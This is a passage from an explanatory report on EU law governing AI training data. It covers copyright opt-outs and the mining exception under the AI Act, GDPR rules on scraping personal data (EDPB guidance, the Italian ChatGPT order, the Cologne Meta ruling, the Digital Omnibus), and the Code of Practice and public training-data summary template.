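### Whether training needs permission

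Recital 105 contains the Act's fullest statement on copyright in training data. Under the recital, any use of protected content requires the rightsholder's authorisation unless an exception applies, and it refers to the two exceptions for text and data mining. If a rightsholder has opted out in an appropriate manner, providers "need to obtain an authorisation from rightsholders" before they mine the work, unless the mining is for scientific research.

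Many readers took Article 53(1)(c) to settle a question left open in 2019, whether the general exception covers generative AI. In May 2024 the blog EU Law Analysis (2024) wrote that the article "dispelled all doubts" about the relevance of Article 4 to AI training. The argument is strong because Article 53(1)(c) is binding, and its instruction to honour opt-outs would make little sense if the exception never applied to training, since there would be nothing to opt out of.

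However, it does not go quite as far as the blog suggests. Under recital 105, developers "may" use mining techniques for "the retrieval and analysis" of content, which leaves room for Rosati's objection that mining may be only one part of training. According to Quintais, some scholars think the exceptions cover all the copying involved in training, others think they cover only part of it, and a third group holds that training a generative model is not mining at all. In February 2025 the European Copyright Society (2025), an association of copyright scholars, still put the scope of the mining exception first on its list of issues for the EU to consider urgently. The AI Act also leaves the Copyright Directive unchanged, so the Court of Justice has the final say, and it had a case on Article 4 pending in July 2026.

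The Society of Audiovisual Authors, which represents screenwriters and directors through their collecting societies, welcomed the policy and the summary as "a first step" in *Artificial Intelligence*. But it objected that the Commission's reading of the mining exception left authors with only an opt-out. Screenwriters who do not opt out receive no payment, and opting out does not guarantee them a licence offer. The Act did not change this, because it requires providers to follow copyright law but gives authors no new rights.

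### Models trained outside the EU

Most of the largest models come from companies in the United States and China, so the opt-out's value depends heavily on whether it binds them. It appears to do so under Recital 106, which states that anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the copyright-policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage "by applying lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union".

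Supporters of taking this literally argue first from fairness. A developer in Paris has to drop every opted-out page from its corpus. If a competitor could train on those pages in Virginia and sell the model in Paris, the rule would mainly punish companies for training in Europe. Supporters also compare the Act to product safety law, which requires goods to meet EU standards wherever they are made. On this view, the Act sets a condition for entering the European market rather than extending European copyright law to Virginia, and a company that dislikes the condition can stay out. Rosati goes further, arguing that the copying is functionally essential to a model sold in Europe, and that this link is enough for European copyright law itself to apply.

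Quintais rejects both arguments in a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support for the project from Meta and Google. His main objection is that copyright is territorial. He borrows an example from the German law professor Alexander Peukert. In it, a company does all its crawling and training in Japan, where the law permits mining more broadly, and then offers the model in Europe, where a publisher who had opted out wants to sue. It is doubtful that a European court could hear the case, because nobody copied anything in Europe. If it did, it would have to apply Japanese law to the training, and the publisher would probably lose. Selling the model in Europe is a separate act and does not change where the copying took place.

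Article 53(1)(c) mentions EU copyright law but not training abroad, and a recital such as Recital 106 cannot create a duty that the article lacks. According to Scannell, this could mean that a provider would need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but the policy would matter only where that law applies, which does not include training in Japan.

The dispute is over what it means to "comply with" an opt-out. On its own, the phrase could refer to the publisher's notice, which exists wherever the crawler's server is. In that case, the article already covers foreign training, and recital 106 only confirms it. But under the Copyright Directive, an opt-out only removes a work from a European exception, so it has no effect in a country where that exception never applied. Both readings are possible, and courts do use recitals to choose between possible readings of an article, so the recital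 is harder to dismiss than its non-binding status suggests. Still, extending the rule to foreign training would be a large change to make by implication. Parliament itself seems unsure that the change has happened, because a draft described by the law blog Inside Global Tech in 2026 included a request for EU copyright law to apply to models sold in Europe wherever they were trained.

Peukert, who later helped lead the drafting of the copyright chapter in the Code of Practice, has suggested a middle way, in which the duty applies when a provider scrapes websites hosted in the EU. Quintais doubts that this would work. Many sites use content delivery networks, which keep copies of pages on servers around the world, so a crawler in Virginia that requests a French newspaper article may receive it from a machine in Virginia. In *Wintersteiger* (2012), a trade mark case, the Court of Justice had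 already refused to base jurisdiction on a server of "uncertain location".

If recital 106 prevails over copyright's territorial limits, a firm that crawls and trains entirely in the United States but sells its model in Europe must find the opt-outs in its corpus and remove those pages, or license them, before training. Because a robots.txt file does not show whether the site's owner is European, the simplest way to comply would be to honour such notices everywhere. If the territorial limits prevail, the firm may train on pages whose owners have opted out under EU law, as long as US law allows the copying. American courts are still working out how far fair use, the flexible US exception to copyright, covers training.

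The firm must publish its training summary regardless of this choice, because that duty applies once the model is on the European market, wherever the copying took place. If the firm keeps a copy of the corpus in a data centre in Dublin, or fine-tunes the model there on scraped pages, Irish copyright law applies directly to those copies, whatever the status of the recital.

A cautious US firm has a practical reason to follow the stricter reading. It can easily filter a corpus before training, but removing a page's influence from a trained model is hard. If a regulator or court later adopted recital 106 in full, the firm might have to retrain the model or withdraw it from Europe.

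## 2023 to 2026: data protection law and scraped personal data

Because copyright is territorial, a US firm may be able to train on pages whose European owners have opted out. But the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies even to companies outside the EU when they process personal data in connection with services they offer to people in the EU. The Italian regulator invoked it against ChatGPT in 2023, when OpenAI had no European headquarters.

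Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, whether a name or picture identifies them directly or a combination of details does so indirectly. News reports, staff pages, product reviews and comment threads contain a lot of it, and a username counts if someone could reasonably link it to its owner. The GDPR treats collecting and storing personal data as processing, so it applies as soon as a crawler saves a page containing such data, even if a filter later discards the page. Nobody can check billions of documents by hand, so anyone who builds a web corpus has to assume that it contains personal data.

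People described in a text keep their data protection rights even when a copyright licence or an exception for text and data mining allows others to copy it. The research exception lets a university mine a publisher's pages despite an opt-out, but the university still needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases to process the personal data on them.

For companies, the realistic legal basis is legitimate interest, which allows them to use personal data without consent unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override the company's interest. Consent is impractical because a crawler's operator doesn't know whose data it has until after collecting it.

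### The Italian order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train the model. It also said that ChatGPT's answers included false statements about people and that the service did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

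In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to justify the training by consent or legitimate interest, not by its contract with users. It also had to let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they had used ChatGPT. If information about them was false, OpenAI had to correct it, or erase it where correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

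The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, didn't order OpenAI to delete the training corpus or the model, and it left open whether legitimate interest was a sufficient legal basis for scraping. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT before identifying a legal basis for processing personal data. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

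### Testing a forum crawl for legitimate interest

By September 2024 national regulators still had no common position on AI training. The Irish authority, which supervises many of the large US technology companies in Europe, put its questions to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national regulators coordinate. The EDPB adopted its answer, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), on 17 December. Under the opinion, a developer can use legitimate interest as its legal basis if it pursues a legitimate interest, it needs the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. The developer must also document its reasoning.

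Suppose a company crawls a motorcycle forum that anyone can read without logging in, to train a chatbot. Members write under usernames, and the posts go back to 2005. Most are about carburettors, but members also name their mechanics, mention where they live and describe crashes and injuries.

The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent as an example of an interest that may qualify. Its footnote on lawfulness mentions processing that violates intellectual property rights or the Copyright Directive. If the forum's operator has validly opted out of mining and the company has no licence, the crawl could therefore fail at this step, before privacy is considered. Copyright permission is close to a precondition for passing the GDPR test, although it can't replace the test.

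Using personal data is necessary only if the data will serve the purpose and no less intrusive method would work as well. Forum conversations help a chatbot learn to converse, but the company wants the phrasing and the repair advice and has no use for the members' identities. It could skip the profile pages and replace usernames and email addresses with invented ones. The EDPB considers such replacement particularly suitable for language models. If a model trained without personal data would do the job just as well, using personal data is unnecessary.

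The balancing test takes more judgement. The members have an interest in controlling what happens to their words, and people who feel watched may stop posting freely. Location and financial details weigh heavily against the company, as do the volume of data and any children among the members. The regulator also asks what members could reasonably expect. The posts are public, which counts in the company's favour, but someone who wrote about a gearbox in 2005 could hardly have expected the post to be used to train a chatbot. A sentence in the company's privacy policy does not create that expectation. The mechanics have a stronger case than the members, because other people put their names online.

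A company that would fail this balancing test can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests waiting between collection and training so that people have time to exercise their rights, letting anyone object without giving reasons, and excluding sites whose operators object to scraping. Measures count only if they go beyond the company's existing duties. Removing usernames that the model never needed, for example, is already compulsory and does not count.

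A company that crawls a forum for AI training data probably complies with EU data protection law if it removes identities, honours objections made in advance and publishes clear information about what it has collected. It probably does not comply if the forum blocks crawlers and promises its members that nobody may train AI on their posts. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives no general verdict and leaves national authorities to assess each case, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same crawl.

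The company must also tell people that it holds their data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (draft, July 2026) include an example very like the motorcycle forum, with posts going back 20 years and no direct identifiers. In that example, a public notice on the developer's website is enough when combined with safeguards such as leaving out pages that identify people directly. In a contrasting example, a developer that collects two years of posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, with full names and email addresses, must write to each of them.

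### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sexual orientation, political opinions, ethnic origin and a few other matters unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. There is an exception for information that a person has "manifestly made public", which may cover a forum member's post about his own spinal injury. It doesn't cover his post about his wife's depression, because she didn't make that information public herself, and a crawler can't distinguish between the two posts.

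Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits processing sensitive personal data, could make web corpora illegal if read literally. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

In its draft guidelines, the EDPB finds a possible limit to the prohibition on processing sensitive data in *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment on search engines. The Court of Justice accepted that a search engine can't check every page in advance, and applied the prohibition only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator had to act when a person asked it to remove a link. The EDPB considers that the same reasoning can cover a developer who collects sensitive data only incidentally, could not have known about or prevented it,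 and takes measures against its spread, provided the processing resembles what a search engine does.

These measures begin before the crawl, with filters and the exclusion of sites that typically contain such data. The developer must delete sensitive data immediately after collecting or identifying it, test whether attackers can extract such data from the model, and block it from the model's answers. After release, the developer must keep monitoring the output.

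The analogy between AI developers and search engines is useful but shaky, because a search engine can remove a link in minutes without losing anything else, whereas a trained model may have absorbed the page's contents. The EDPB warns that the Court of Justice's judgment on search engines is not a general exemption, but it doesn't explain which similarities to a search engine are close enough for the judgment to apply. A developer who relies on the analogy takes the risk that the Court won't extend the judgment to AI.

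### Objection, erasure and unlawfully trained models

Anyone whose data a company uses on the basis of legitimate interest can object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. It can comply before training by deleting the person's posts from the corpus, but the EDPB concedes that personal data is hard to delete from a trained model. The board therefore emphasizes letting people object before training starts, for example through a list where they can enter their accounts on particular sites before the crawl.

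Good privacy practice can also make these rights harder to use. If the company has removed usernames from the forum posts, it may no longer know which posts belong to the member who complains. The GDPR doesn't require it to collect more data just to find out, so the member has to supply the details. For text a model has memorised, the EDPB suggests a procedure for reporting the prompt that produced the person's data, so the developer can reproduce the problem.

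When a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, suspend the processing or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate. The European Data Protection Board mentions retraining as a remedy that might make such an order unnecessary.

If a model was trained in breach of the GDPR, the consequences for its later use depend on whether it still contains personal data. If it does and the company that trained it also runs it, the breach counts against that company in any new balancing test. If another company deploys the model, that company should have checked where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach does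 not make that operation unlawful.

However, it is hard to show that a model is anonymous. The EDPB says the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from the model or obtain it through queries, even unintentionally, must be insignificant. It says regulators should look for tests against known attacks, such as membership inference, which tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Researchers have repeatedly extracted memorised passages from large language models, so few developers of web-trained models can count on being able to show anonymity.

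### The Cologne decision on Meta

The most important court decision so far on AI training under the GDPR concerned a platform's use of its own users' posts. In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May.

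The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and saw no less intrusive method that would have worked as well. In the balancing test, it gave weight to Meta's use of only public posts, which search engines could also find. Meta had also committed to removing direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or set their posts to private before training began. The court doubted that people could have expected this use of posts written before Meta first announced its plans in 2024, but found that Meta's interest prevailed even for those posts.

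The court also drew on the search engine cases in its treatment of sensitive data. It held that when users had posted sensitive information about other people, the prohibition took effect only when the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data. The EDPB's draft guidelines a year later are stricter and say that developers should filter for such data without waiting for a complaint.

The decision came in interim proceedings, on a summary examination, and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It is also less helpful to independent scrapers, because the judges were persuaded partly by safeguards that depend on contact with users. Meta could notify its users inside the app and offer them a form, but the company that crawls the motorcycle forum has no contact with the members and can't easily do the same. Neither company has such contact with people who appear in other people's posts but have no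 account.

### The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping

The July 2026 draft applies the GDPR to scraping step by step. It covers private organisations that scrape data from other people's sites to train or fine-tune generative AI, hire someone to do so, or reuse a dataset someone else scraped. It leaves out companies' use of their own data, as in the Meta case, and the role of organisations that only hold datasets for others. The GDPR still applies to those organisations, but the draft gives them no advice on how to comply.

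A developer who hires a scraper and gives it instructions is normally responsible for the result. If the developer downloads an existing corpus instead, the EDPB treats the compiler and the developer as each responsible for their own processing. A company that trains on FineWeb2 therefore has to run its own legitimate interest test, whatever the compilers did.

The data minimisation principle allows a company to use only the personal data it needs. The EDPB accepts that this does not rule out training on very large volumes of data, but expects the company to take the steps below. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the motorcycle forum.

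| When | Step | For the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crawl | Consider synthetic data instead of personal data | Generate artificial repair dialogues |
| Before the crawl | Define precise criteria for collection | Take only the repair sections |
| Before the crawl | Map and list the data | Note which types of page contain names |
| Before the crawl | Filter out categories that the model does not need | Skip the members' location map |
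| Before the crawl | Exclude sites that by their nature hold data on minors or similar sensitive data | Leave out a site for teenage riders |
| Before the crawl | Exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping | Check for robots.txt rules and CAPTCHAs |
| During and after | Filter out data with a recognisable format | Delete phone numbers |
| During and after | Where feasible, use synthetic data, or anonymise or pseudonymise | Replace usernames with placeholders |

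Most of this resembles good engineering practice. Synthetic data is a less convincing alternative, since a program that can write plausible forum posts has usually been trained on real ones. For accuracy, the EDPB recommends using official and well-maintained sources, dating each item and spot-checking for factual errors, which suits a company directory better than a corpus meant to show how people talk.

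The transparency the EDPB wants would take more work than many developers do now. When developers can't inform people individually, it wants them to publish a notice that lists their sources as completely as possible and describes the crawler. It also considers it good practice to publish a searchable list of the domain names and URLs of the scraped pages, with the dates of collection, so that people could check whether a crawler had visited a page about them.

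The board also gives two examples of how balancing might come out. A company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. A text developer generally passes the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible content that people have clearly made public themselves, respects copyright opt-outs, limits memorisation and names its sources. Hardly any general web crawl meets the second description, because so many pages are about people who didn't write them.

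### Sites that block crawlers

The EDPB's most discussed advice is to leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping through technical means, such as robots.txt, the newer ai.txt or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out). The 2024 opinion listed this among extra safeguards that might help a developer pass the balancing test. The draft also treats it as a minimisation step, so a developer who crawls such a site may have trouble meeting the minimisation requirement before the balancing test begins.

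This could partly undo the copyright exception for private research institutes, which lets them mine a site even if its owner has opted out. Under the draft guidelines, they should avoid such a site if it contains personal data and uses one of these signals. A German non-profit building a corpus might therefore have copyright permission for pages that data protection authorities expect it to skip.

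Blocking scrapers also affects whether a platform's users can reasonably expect their data to be scraped for AI training. In the EDPB's example, they can't reasonably expect it if the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and publicly refuses AI training, but they can if the platform is freely accessible, doesn't prohibit scraping, and warns them that it might happen. However, the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent.

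Zyte, an Irish company that sells web scraping services, attacks this reasoning in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*. It points out that robots.txt manages crawler traffic and can't distinguish personal data from anything else on a page. Platform operators, not the people who post there, usually decide what the file contains. Someone may post on a social network to reach the public even though the operator shuts out AI crawlers. Zyte also fears that the rule would create accidental monopolies. A large platform that trains AI on its users' posts, as Meta does, could indeed keep doing so while blocking every competitor's crawler.

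Zyte has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, but its first two points are correct within limits. They are stronger objections to the minimisation step than to the balancing test. Whether a site blocks crawlers has little to do with how much personal data a model needs. It does affect what users can foresee, which is separate from what they want, and members of a site that promises to keep bots out may well post more freely. Zyte also overstates the weight the draft gives to a technical file when it calls the file close to decisive, because both examples depend partly on what the platform has told its users.

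Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a legal blog article, raises a different objection. It says the EDPB acknowledges that developers may not know what they have collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but argues that the requirements don't always take these limits into account. For example, under the rule on sensitive data, developers should delete an item from the dataset as soon as they identify it, but for the trained model the rule offers only output filters, retraining and the hope of better unlearning methods.

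The EDPB invited comments on the draft guidelines from 8 July to 30 October 2026. In October it published a four-page summary for developers. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, reports that the summary repeats the advice to avoid sites that block scraping. The board may still change the text before it adopts a final version. The final guidelines will not be law, but national regulators will probably follow them, so a cautious developer would already treat a robots.txt block as a reason to leave a site out of a dataset.

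### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The proposal would add an Article 88c on the development and operation of AI. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it would allow the use of ordinary personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, with safeguards including an unconditional right to object. It would also permit leftover sensitive data in AI development where removing it would take disproportionate effort.

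The national governments in the Council changed their position on Article 88c during 2026. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text of 15 April explicitly rejected the article. The Council's drafters later mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital. In September, a group of business associations objected in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would not give companies enough certainty. On 21 October, the Council agreed on a negotiating position that restored the article as Article 88bis, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

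The table compares the three versions. The Council's column follows Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, a German account of the mandate.

| Issue | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible under the general rule | Express provision | Express provision |
| Right to object | Conditional | Unconditional | The existing, conditional right |
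| Leftover sensitive data | No express exception | Permitted if removal takes disproportionate effort | Permitted if incidental; delete if found, or keep it out of outputs if deletion is technically impossible |
| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | Unchanged, with a new rule for pseudonymised data |

Under the Council's rule on pseudonymised data, data stripped of direct identifiers would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. A developer who bought a dataset as such a recipient could train on it outside the GDPR. If the developer passed the data to someone who could identify the people, the GDPR would apply again.

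Supporters' main argument is legal certainty. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, but each national authority can judge the same training run differently, and the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* warns that a recital alone would leave these differences in place. As Morrison Foerster observe, however, the Commission's own text would let member states require consent for AI development, which could divide the single market again.

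The Austrian privacy organisation noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, rejects the change altogether. In *AI* (2026), it calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" under which companies' profits would typically prevail over privacy. It objects that the rule would cover people who were never customers of an AI company, and data they posted decades ago. It argues that the large US companies that already hold the most data would benefit most, and that the Council's safeguards only restate existing duties.

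noyb is right about the safeguards, and the Council's text is weaker than the Commission's on objections. The claim that AI processing would automatically become lawful goes too far if Cornelißen reads the text correctly. The new article refers to the GDPR's existing legitimate interest clause, and the balancing test is part of that clause. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of European digital rights groups, makes the more careful objection that a special rule for AI risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. Judges who read in the statute that AI training may rest on legitimate interest would probably be slower to find that it doesn't.

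The rule on legitimate interest would change fairly little for the company crawling the motorcycle forum, which would still have to show that it needs the posts and that the members' interests don't override its own. The rule on sensitive data would make more difference, because an explicit exception would replace the uncertain analogy with search engines. The company could keep a corpus in which its filters had missed some mentions of injuries, as long as it deleted those it found.

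Reports conflict on how Germany voted in the Council. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany voted against the position with Austria and Estonia, while noyb counts Germany among the supporters. Germany may have supported the article on AI but opposed the package for other reasons, since its reported complaints concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

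As of December 2026, Parliament has no position. The presentation slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* gave the second quarter of 2026 as the expected date for a draft report from Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees. In early October, the political camps were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It cannot negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission until then, so developers still have to justify each crawl under the unamended GDPR.

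## 2024 to 2026: the Code of Practice and the public summary of training data

Data protection authorities judge crawls case by case, but since July 2025 companies have had written instructions for the AI Act's two duties on training data, which are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the data. The voluntary Code of Practice describes what the policy should contain, and the European Commission's compulsory template specifies each field of the summary.

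### How the drafts changed

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). The Commission published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and expected a final version by 2 May 2025 (Foerg, 2024, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released*). The final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

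The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) simplified the copyright section by merging seven measures from the second draft into three. It still had a separate measure for datasets that signatories had not crawled themselves, which would have committed them to making reasonable efforts to find out whether the original crawler had followed robots.txt.

The final Code dropped that measure and notes only that copyright law continues to apply to material scraped by third parties. A company can therefore train on a corpus derived from Common Crawl and meet all its commitments under the Code without checking how the pages were collected. The company can still be liable for infringement if the corpus contains pages whose owners had opted out. This gap is large because most language models draw on Common Crawl.

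### The five copyright measures

Signatories first commit to write a copyright policy in a single document covering all their models on the EU market, and to assign staff to carry it out. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish a summary, so rightsholders may never see what the policy contains.

Under the second measure, crawlers run by or for a signatory must not get around paywalls or other effective technical barriers. They must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. An EU website is supposed to link to the official lists. The rule does not cover a pirate library that no authority has listed yet, although copying from it may still be illegal.

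The third measure requires signatories' crawlers to obey robots.txt. Signatories also commit to honouring other machine-readable opt-outs once these are adopted by standards bodies or agreed through an EU-level process. They publish information about their crawlers and let rightsholders receive automatic updates, for instance through a web feed.

A rightsholder may still opt out in any other way that the Copyright Directive allows. For example, a French newspaper might forbid mining in its terms of use but not in its robots.txt file. A signatory that copies the newspaper's articles onto a server in Paris may follow the Code's crawling rule and still infringe French copyright, because the French decree of 2022 recognises opt-outs in terms of use. The Code warns signatories to check national law before copying anything in a member state.

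Newspapers also worry that opting out of AI training will reduce their traffic from search engines. The Code encourages signatories that run a search engine, such as Google, to ensure that an opt-out does not directly harm how a site is indexed, but it does not require this.

The fourth measure covers model outputs. Signatories must use proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way, and their terms of use must prohibit infringing uses. Developers of open-source models can't enforce such terms in the same way, so a warning in the documentation is enough. The AI Act had left unclear whether a copyright policy must cover outputs, but companies that sign the Code accept that it must.

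Finally, signatories name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from rightsholders and collecting societies. They must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but may ignore those that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat an earlier complaint by the same rightsholder. The measure does not require them to delete material from a corpus or to pay for it.

### Signatories and refusals

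Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. At the same time, the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

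Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the list of signatories.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. An earlier version of the page listed 28. Eight names have since gone and one is new, but none of the large developers has left.

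A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice still needs a copyright policy and has to convince the AI Office by other means that it complies. Meta, which didn't sign, therefore has the same legal duty to identify opt-outs as Google, which did, but it can't point to the Code as evidence of compliance.

### The template, field by field

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) appeared on 24 July 2025, after a consultation that drew over 430 responses. The summary covers all training data, protected or not, from the first training run to later fine-tuning.

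| Field | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| Provider and model | Names, contact details, any model it was built on, date of entry to the EU market |
| Size and content | A size range for each type of data (text, images, audio, video), kinds of content, languages, latest collection date |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the others |
| Licensed data | Whether the provider has commercial licences, and for which types of data |
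| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The provider's own scraping | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, collection period, kinds of site, most relevant domains |
| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which of its services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books the provider scanned |
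| Data processing | How the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The size ranges are very broad. For text there are three: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Olmo 3, with 5.93 trillion tokens, would be in the same range as a model trained on 2 billion.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A company with 10 terabytes of public text would have to name every dataset that contributed more than 300 gigabytes after filtering. A provider may not split a dataset to stay under the limit.

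Common Crawl's releases count as public datasets, even though they consist of scraped pages. The summary's list of domains covers only sites that the provider crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. A provider that took all its web pages from Common Crawl would link to the releases it used and would not have to list any domains.

Web pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a user's question don't have to appear in the public summary unless the provider also trains the model on them. A news site may worry more about this use than about training, because users who get the answer from the chatbot may not visit the site.

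### How many domains a provider must list

For its own crawl, a provider lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

| Domains used for training | Large provider (10%) | 5% of domains | Small provider lists |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
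| 8,000 | 800 | 400 | 400 |

Small companies list 5% of the domains they crawled or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list therefore stops growing once a crawl reaches 20,000 domains, so a start-up that crawls 3 million domains discloses one in 3,000.

To produce the list, a company has to record how much content from each domain was used in training. Anyone who builds a corpus with a crawler now has a reason to keep that record from the start, along with the crawler's name and the crawl dates.

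### What a rightsholder still cannot learn

If a large provider crawls 3 million domains, it can leave 2.7 million of them off the list. Domains are ranked by volume, so a poet's small website with 60 short poems will almost certainly be left out. If her poems are on a blogging platform, the list may show the platform's domain but not her blog. Copies of her poems on other people's sites don't appear under her name.

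Even if her domain is on the list, she learns only that the provider used something from it, not which poems it used or whether its crawler checked her robots.txt file. The Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders' requests about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries will help rightsholders judge how far providers have met the conditions for lawful mining. This is optimistic, because providers describe their general method for respecting opt-outs, which tells a rightsholder little about what happened on a particular site. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, a rightsholder who sues will usually have to prove that a developer used the work and infringed their rights.

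### Trade secrets and the case for more detail

Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* describes developers as increasingly reluctant to disclose their data as competition grows. Developers mainly argue that the choice and proportions of sources help make one model better than another, and that a competitor could copy them from a detailed summary without paying for the experiments behind them. The Commission largely accepted this argument. Providers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources or how they select data to improve a model's abilities. They disclose least about licensed data because those rightsholders already know about the deal.

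Disclosure could also expose companies to lawsuits in the United States. The Law Society of Ireland warns that this risk might discourage some developers from launching in Europe. The commercial concern is real, but avoiding lawsuits is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting technical know-how.

Rightsholders wanted a list of works, or something close to it. The French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright (CSPLA, 2024) argued that the AI Act does not rule out a list of protected content and that a summary of the main sources would not be enough. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the think tank Open Future, objects that the Commission adopted the categories of data Open Future had proposed but replaced the proposed precise figures with broad ranges.

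The trade-secret argument is convincing for proportions and filters but less so for domain names. Website owners can often see in their server logs that a company's crawler has visited, and a bare list of domains would not show competitors how much text came from each. Publishing the remaining 90% would take a large provider little extra work, since it has to rank all the domains anyway. A list of individual works would be much harder to produce, as Quintais pointed out while Parliament was drafting its version of the Act. Demands for itemised disclosure have since become part of the debate on new copyright legislation.

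In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects more generally that rules about a dataset's composition leave the practices and reasoning behind it hidden. For example, the template would not require the engineers behind Olmo 3 to explain how they judged the quality of web pages.

### The timetable

The provider of any model that entered the EU market on or after 2 August 2025 must publish a summary by the day of the model's release. If the provider later trains the model on more data, the provider must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of older models have until August 2027 and may leave out information they can't reconstruct with reasonable effort, as long as they explain why.

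The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. A company that released a model in September 2025 without a summary was breaking the law but faced no penalty for almost a year. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

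A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in August 2026. The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on the original date.

### The summaries published so far

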